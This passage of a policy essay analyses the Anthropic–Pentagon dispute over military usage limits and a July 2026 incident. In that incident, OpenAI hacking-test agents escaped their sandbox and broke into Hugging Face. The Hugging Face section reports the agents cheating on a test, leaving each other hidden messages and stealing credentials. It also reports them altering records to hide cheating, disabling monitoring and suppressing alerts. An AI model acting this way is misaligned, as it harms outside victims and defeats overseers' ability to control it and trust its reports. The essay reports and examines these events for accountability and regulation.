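The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited. He ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Even so, the limits could still restrict the department, because the two sides could disagree about borderline cases, such as whether analysing location data bought from phone apps counts as mass surveillance. Emil Michael,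 the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably find it alarming.

The argument has two weaknesses. The executive branch often decides for itself whether a secret programme is lawful, at least until a court or Congress finds out about it. "Lawful" also covers anything the law hasn't yet addressed, as Anthropic argued about surveillance.

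More importantly, the argument shows only that the department does not have to buy a product on terms it dislikes. Amodei accepted that and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Thayer (2026) defended the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* but agreed that "A company may criticize the government and decline its business."

### From a deadline to a blacklist

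At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then threatened that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also threatened that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

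| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with it |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and notifies it |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
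| 26 March | Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocks both orders and one designation |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin strikes down the designation before her and blocks both orders permanently |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

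An ordinary customer can only take its business elsewhere. If the department had done that, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $100 million a year, and perhaps some related work. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. A company in a lawsuit has an incentive to estimate high, but a gap that large is plausible because Hegseth's order covered everyone who did business with the military. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, the department moved from utilitarian power to coercive power within three days.

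The Pentagon was also a definitive stakeholder, with power, a deadline and a respectable claim that elected officials should direct the armed forces. Amodei gave that claim a great deal of attention, trading emails and draft contract language with Michael for three months, but he still said no.

### What Judge Lin protected

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review designations under one of them. In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She gave four main reasons:

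- **Free speech.** The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for criticising it. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, and that the government had not shown it would have taken them anyway.
- **Due process.** The government generally has to warn a domestic company and hear its side before labelling it a security risk, unless the matter is urgent. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.
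- **The supply chain law.** The statute before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She read it as covering covert acts, and Anthropic had argued about its contract openly. Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress what milder measures he had considered.
- **Lack of authority.** The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

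Lin thought the stated reasons for the designation were a pretext. Hegseth announced the designation, and Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying it the following Monday. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

The free speech ruling depends on whether the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, which is difficult to establish. The government said it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin replied that the department had accepted the limits for two years and raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The timing doesn't settle this, because Anthropic's public statement of 26 February was also its refusal to sign. Michael's memo is better evidence, since it cites Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason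 its risk level had risen. The breadth of the orders also supports Lin, because Trump's ban covered agencies with no part in national security, which makes little sense as a precaution against sabotage.

Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limits in public without punishment, but not the limits themselves. She wrote that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, and her order did not require it to use Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. A company that had quietly turned down the same clause would have had a much weaker free speech claim, although it could still have made the other three arguments.

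### What the appeals court allowed

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military supplies during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

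Its September ruling concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever their motives. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Anthropic had argued that it has no hidden way into a model once the department has installed it, and in San Francisco the government stopped claiming otherwise. The appeals judges answered that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. This is a fair point, because the department tests every version before using it, but no known test can rule out hidden behaviour in a large model. The same is true of every other developer's models, though.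 The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than theirs, and Anthropic stood out because it had openly refused to sign.

The two rulings are partly compatible. Lin ruled on the president's ban, Hegseth's contractor boycott and a designation under a narrower law, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with her reading of that law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. The appeals ruling matters more for safety commitments because, if it stands, a company can lose its military business, including work as a subcontractor, for insisting on a limit, even if it does so politely.

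Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk a designation.

After the ruling, Hegseth posted: "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. By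 late November, the full court had not decided whether to do so.

For now, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon but can work for other agencies. Defence contractors may use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk explained when the courts first split in April. By 11 September, before the appeals had finished, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

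Other parts of the government were less willing to stop working with Anthropic. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities. News reports that month indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

### What OpenAI and xAI agreed

Hegseth had told Amodei that many of the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. In February, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's order against Anthropic.

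OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", but said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had put them into the agreement. It planned to rely partly on technical safeguards it would run itself, whereas Anthropic had relied on contract terms. In the passages OpenAI published, however, the ban on directing autonomous weapons applied only where law or department policy already required human control, so it added little to the department's existing rules.

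Amodei told staff in a memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the department had said was "just straight up lies". OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't make them wrong.

Other critics made similar complaints about the surveillance terms. Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement. He said the agreement would now explicitly bar intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. That brought it closer to Anthropic's limit, though the word "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that the department regards as incidental. Kalinowski, the robotics leader, resigned over the contract after the change, so her resignation can't have caused it. She thought the company should have deliberated longer about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

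The department had therefore accepted from OpenAI a limit similar to one it had punished Anthropic for keeping. This fits Lin's view that officials were punishing a critic, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's terms were weak enough for the department to accept. Choosing between these would require closely comparing the full contracts, and the companies have not published them. The Intercept had to sue to obtain military records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

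The rivals' agreements also reduce what Anthropic achieved by holding out. Anthropic kept Claude out of two uses, but the department can use Grok for anything it considers lawful. Anthropic had faced the same problem with its promise to pause development. Refusing the department's terms was easier to sustain than a pause, because Anthropic lost customers but could keep developing its models.

### Who helped Anthropic hold out

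Anthropic's customers mostly added to the pressure. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and defence contractors began reviewing whether they could keep using Claude. These customers may not have disagreed with the limits, but they feared for their own government contracts, and Hegseth's order turned that fear into pressure on Anthropic.

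Some of the same businesses supported Anthropic in court through their trade associations, which feared that the government could treat their members the same way. Employees of rival companies also opposed Anthropic's exclusion, though their employers stood to gain from it. In March, staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington in a personal capacity, and 38 people working at major AI companies supported Anthropic in San Francisco. Lin cited the 38 as evidence that the government's actions discouraged experts from discussing the dangers of AI. Their brief probably did not decide the case, since the government had not disputed that point.

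The public had no direct part in the dispute, although one of the limits existed to protect Americans from surveillance by their own government. Civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, retired military leaders and 149 former judges filed briefs as outsiders to the case. By late April, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic in the Washington case and one, by Thayer, supported the department, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The briefs could show that many respected people thought Anthropic's claim legitimate, but the decision belonged to the three judges, and two of them ruled against the company.

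The most useful help was Lin's injunction of 26 March, which suspended most of the measures within a month. Without it, Anthropic might have had to choose between its limits and several billion dollars of revenue while the lawsuits went on. But Lin could protect the limits only because Anthropic wanted to keep them. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, none of the people who later supported him in court would have had the right to object.

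## OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026: what a crisis changed

While Anthropic and the Pentagon waited for the courts to rule on their dispute, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents taking one of these tests escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack, which nobody had told the agents to carry out, lasted about two and a half days.

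The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stuck agents began leaving each other messages, got onto the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack. They took passwords and other credentials, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data, but none of this improved their scores. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the attack, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

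### What OpenAI had promised

In the complaint he filed that November, the California Attorney General said OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) strong enough to keep them from doing damage outside. He said OpenAI had also assured the public of strict control and constant oversight. These are an opponent's paraphrases, and OpenAI's exact words may have been more cautious.

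OpenAI's own account still shows a large gap in its monitoring. It had systems that checked the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these hacking tests. It had also switched off the filters that stop its products from helping hackers, to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible way to measure a danger, but it left OpenAI relying on the sandbox. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

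### Who noticed first

According to the complaint, OpenAI "claims" that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI's August technical report gives a more complicated account. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own systems set off an investigation. The two companies compared findings on 20 July and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

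So Hugging Face detected the break-in first, and OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible partly from its own evidence. But OpenAI had also missed at least three earlier warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were probing OpenAI's network. The on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop it.
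- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They closed the routes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The leaders handling the problem on 5 July did not know about the agents' messages, although colleagues had seen them in May. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led it to act sooner.

Nobody outside the company could have acted on any of them. On 26 May, for example, agents used exposed user credentials to create a page on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI did not disclose this until its August report. It says it has no evidence that the episode was connected to the July attack.

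### Who acted, and with what power

| 2026 | Who | What they did | Power they already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems | Evidence from its own servers, and a possible claim for damages |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Disclosed that its models were responsible | Control of the tests and the models |
| 3 August | 15 states, led by Iowa | Demanded records and a halt to such tests | Consumer protection and privacy laws |
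| 10 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | Told a hearing that the attack was not reportable under SB 53 | A right to receive incident reports |
| September | California's attorney general | Announced a formal investigation, then served a subpoena at the end of the month | Consumer protection and nuisance law, and the 2025 agreement with OpenAI |
| 18 September | Governor Gavin Newsom | Ordered work on new safety rules | Authority over state agencies |
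| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | The same laws as in September |
| 18 November | Newsom's administration | Proposed a stronger safety law | The power to propose, but not to legislate |

Hugging Face had an urgent claim from the moment it found the intruders, and unlike most people protected by a safety commitment, it could show losses of its own. It could probably have sued. Instead it cooperated with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's first announcement that he was "grateful for the collaboration" (OpenAI, 2026). The two companies already did business together, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. A victim in that position may get more from cooperating than from suing, but the public can't rely on it to press for more than its own protection.

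Hugging Face published a long report of its own in late July. OpenAI released only a short update the same day and promised a full account later. Fortune (2026) reported that by then security researchers and executives across the AI industry were pressing OpenAI to share more. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, the attack had also "prompted fresh calls for curbs" on AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026).

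The 15 states responded in less than two weeks. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), they told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They asked it to preserve all relevant records, protect any employee who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of test that led to the attack until it could show that it had such tests under control. The letter had no legal force, but each attorney general could follow it with an investigation or a lawsuit. The coalition included Alabama, Texas and Florida, so concern about the attack extended beyond California and beyond one party.

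In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, the attorneys general went from dominant to definitive stakeholders. The attack gave them an urgent reason to use their existing powers, though it gave them no new ones. This fits well with Alpaslan and colleagues' account of crises.

### What OpenAI changed before any court was involved

OpenAI had already stopped the hacking test on 20 July, two weeks before the states asked it to. It made most of its other changes in the five weeks after the attack:

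- It initially cut off outside network access from the research environment in which the agents had been running.
- By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.
- It now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all such training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
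- If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI took these costly steps without a court order or a fine. It had an unusually strong self-interest in acting, because the agents had attacked OpenAI too. Between 13 and 19 July they gained full control of part of its research network and reached some of its stored passwords and keys. OpenAI could hardly leave its network open to them, whereas xAI could keep Grok's sexualised images online with little direct harm to itself. Outside pressure probably had more effect on how much OpenAI published than on whether it repaired the sandbox.

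The pause is also relevant to Anthropic's argument that a company that stopped alone would fall behind. OpenAI stopped part of its training, moved staff to security and safety work, and still released GPT-6 Astra in the first half of September. It evidently kept its place among the leading developers after pausing for a few weeks, though it might have lost it after pausing for a year.

Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for many of these changes. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, published an independent report in August, but it was about why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings about the break-in.

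### What the safety committee did

The 2025 agreement with California had strengthened the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's charity, which can require safeguards and halt a release. In July OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the attack and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. There is no public record of the committee ordering anything.

It may not have needed to, since executives had already stopped the test. It may also have asked for some of the changes in private, as it did with the earlier delays, which became public only when its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit.

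The committee's clearest power was to stop the release of Astra, which came about eight weeks after the attack. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, and some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's own network on 19 July had run on an experimental model from the same family. The committee did not stop the release, and it is unknown whether it set conditions first.

California's lawsuit names both the charity and the company as defendants. But the attorney general, Rob Bonta, based the case mainly on laws that apply to any business, not on the 2025 agreement or charity law. That was probably wise, since the agreement sets no penalty.

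### Two ways to sue

Bonta's first theory is that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safety. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. He alleges that OpenAI's statements about its sandboxes and monitoring were misleading because the company knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws.

The result may depend on how specific OpenAI's promises were. If it told the public that it constantly monitored tests like these, its August report is close to an admission that it did not. If it said only that it used robust monitoring, it can reply that it did so on many other training runs. OpenAI can also argue that it believed the sandbox was secure and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The warnings in May, June and early July weaken that argument for the attack itself,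 but OpenAI made some of its promises before those warnings.

The second theory is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably harms or endangers many people. Traditional examples include foul air and blocked roads. Bonta argues that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer could be a victim of OpenAI's next loss of control. This theory does not depend on what OpenAI promised, so a company that had never mentioned sandboxes could still create a nuisance by letting its agents attack strangers.

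That makes the nuisance claim important for safety commitments. Unlike deception law and SB 53, nuisance law gives companies no reason to promise less. But the claim is less certain to succeed, because the known harm fell mainly on a few companies and the danger to everyone else is still in the future. A judge might also ask whether any nuisance remains after OpenAI's changes. Bonta needs to show that it does, and the later incidents he describes are his best evidence.

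He has asked for civil penalties, an order that OpenAI change its practices, an order to end the nuisance, and the surrender of any profits from the practices he objects to. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025. If it counted each misled user instead, the total could be far larger. The profits are also hard to calculate, since OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack. The order to change its practices would therefore probably matter most, because it would let a judge enforce improvements that OpenAI can currently reverse whenever it likes.

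### What California alleges and what OpenAI admits

No court has ruled on any of the claims. The two sides agree that the attack happened, and they agree on many of the facts about how, but they disagree about what those facts mean.

| | California's allegation | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the attack | An "entirely foreseeable" result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment | A rare and unexpected combination of events that "should never have occurred" |
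| Early warnings | OpenAI ignored or missed them | Some should have led to an earlier response |
| Other incidents | OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing | In July, "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services |
| Cooperation with the state | OpenAI has stonewalled | OpenAI has engaged "constructively" |

The figure of 80 comes from Bonta's complaint, which says OpenAI recently admitted it to his office. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, did not dispute it in the remarks that Boone quotes. The figure could be consistent with what OpenAI said in July, because a "loss of control" could cover anything from an agent reaching a forbidden website to another break-in. The complaint describes some serious cases, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held health information. But without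 a list of the incidents, outsiders can't tell how many of the 80 were that serious.

Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide one. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with some public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If a judge agrees that this was too little, the state can ask for an order requiring OpenAI to hand over more. An attorney general can therefore already use investigative powers to demand more than SB 53 requires companies to report, but doing so has taken months.

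Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The labs may share that challenge, but this is a weak answer to the first theory, which is about what OpenAI told the public. It also makes sense for an attorney general with limited staff to start with the company whose agents carried out a documented attack.

OpenAI has a better complaint, which is that the lawsuit gives other companies a reason to disclose less. Bonta draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress alerts. A developer that had published less would have been harder to sue. Companies that admitted missing their climate targets had a similar problem. A court could reduce the problem by penalising candid companies less, but silence would still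 be safer unless companies had a duty to report.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law covers death or bodily injury caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that would count as catastrophic.

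SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, but it exempts tests designed to elicit such behaviour. This definition was arguably the closest fit. OpenAI had designed its test to see whether agents could hack assigned targets, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and it later found that some had tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating. The state could have argued that this behaviour met the definition, but "materially increased" is vague enough to support either answer.

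Legislators had deliberately narrowed the law. According to a 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Near misses therefore often go unreported, though they may hold the same lessons as disasters. Pho reports that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

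The gap made little difference to the July attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack one day after linking it to its agents, and SB 53 would have allowed 15 days. The gap matters much more for the other incidents, which officials had to uncover through an investigation. But if one developer can lose control of its agents 80 times, a broad reporting duty could produce hundreds of reports a year, and the state would need staff who can tell a minor lapse from the start of something dangerous.

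OpenAI also says it wants stronger rules, as long as they apply to everyone. Altman called for federal regulation in September, and after the lawsuit Pusateri said OpenAI wanted to advance "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". OpenAI has commercial reasons to want this. Its new controls have delayed its research "at significant cost", and a general law would burden its rivals similarly. OpenAI might also be able to cite a clear standard in its defense when a state accuses it of carelessness. But its stated concern is also reasonable, because it expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar hacking abilities soon.

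### What California proposed

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, including a way to shut down dangerous models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Two months later his administration published its recommendations, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out:

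| Weakness in SB 53 | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Many incidents without injuries go unreported | Companies report a wider range of safety incidents |
| Companies write their own standards | The state sets minimum standards for every AI company |
| No general requirement for outside testing | Independent testing during training, development and use |
| No express power to stop a dangerous model | The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |

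The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

The proposal to require testing during training and development directly addresses the July attack, since those agents escaped before their model had reached any customers. Minimum standards would also reduce the incentive to write vague safety frameworks, because a company could no longer avoid an obligation by leaving it out. A shutdown order would be less useful against an attack like the one on Hugging Face. That attack was over before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so the state would have had nobody to send the order to in time.

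These are only recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. "That trust is earned through verification, not pinky promises," Becerra said, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The article is based on a release from Newsom's office and quotes only supporters. One of them, the auditing non-profit AVERI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or act under his existing powers instead of waiting.

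The proposal came quickly partly because it could build on the bill Newsom vetoed, much as the Bangladesh Accord came quickly because a draft already existed. But the Accord was a contract that clothing brands could sign within weeks. A California bill has to pass two chambers, and AI companies will have months to argue for amendments like those that narrowed SB 53.

### Whether attention has lasted

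More than four months after the attack, official attention in California was greater than it had been in August, partly because the attack was not the last incident. OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring gave officials another reason to act, and the governor's office cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests. If July's attack had been the only incident, attention might have faded as quickly as it does after most corporate scandals.

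The investigation and the lawsuit also keep officials' attention on OpenAI's promises without much news coverage. A subpoena must be answered even if reporters stop writing about Hugging Face, and Bonta's lawyers will keep working on the case after public interest fades. Boone reports that OpenAI was already facing suits from at least eight other states over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to children and adults. The company therefore had several reasons to keep state officials content.

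The attack helped produce the voluntary White House Accord, but no federal law. OpenAI kept publishing what went wrong, and in early November it reported research suggesting that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that, on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. The lawsuit can't have been the only cause, because arrangements with four organisations take time and the Accord already called for outside checks. But OpenAI has continued to release more capable models, and a company can drop its own monitoring rules as easily as it adopted them, unless a judge or a new law stops it.
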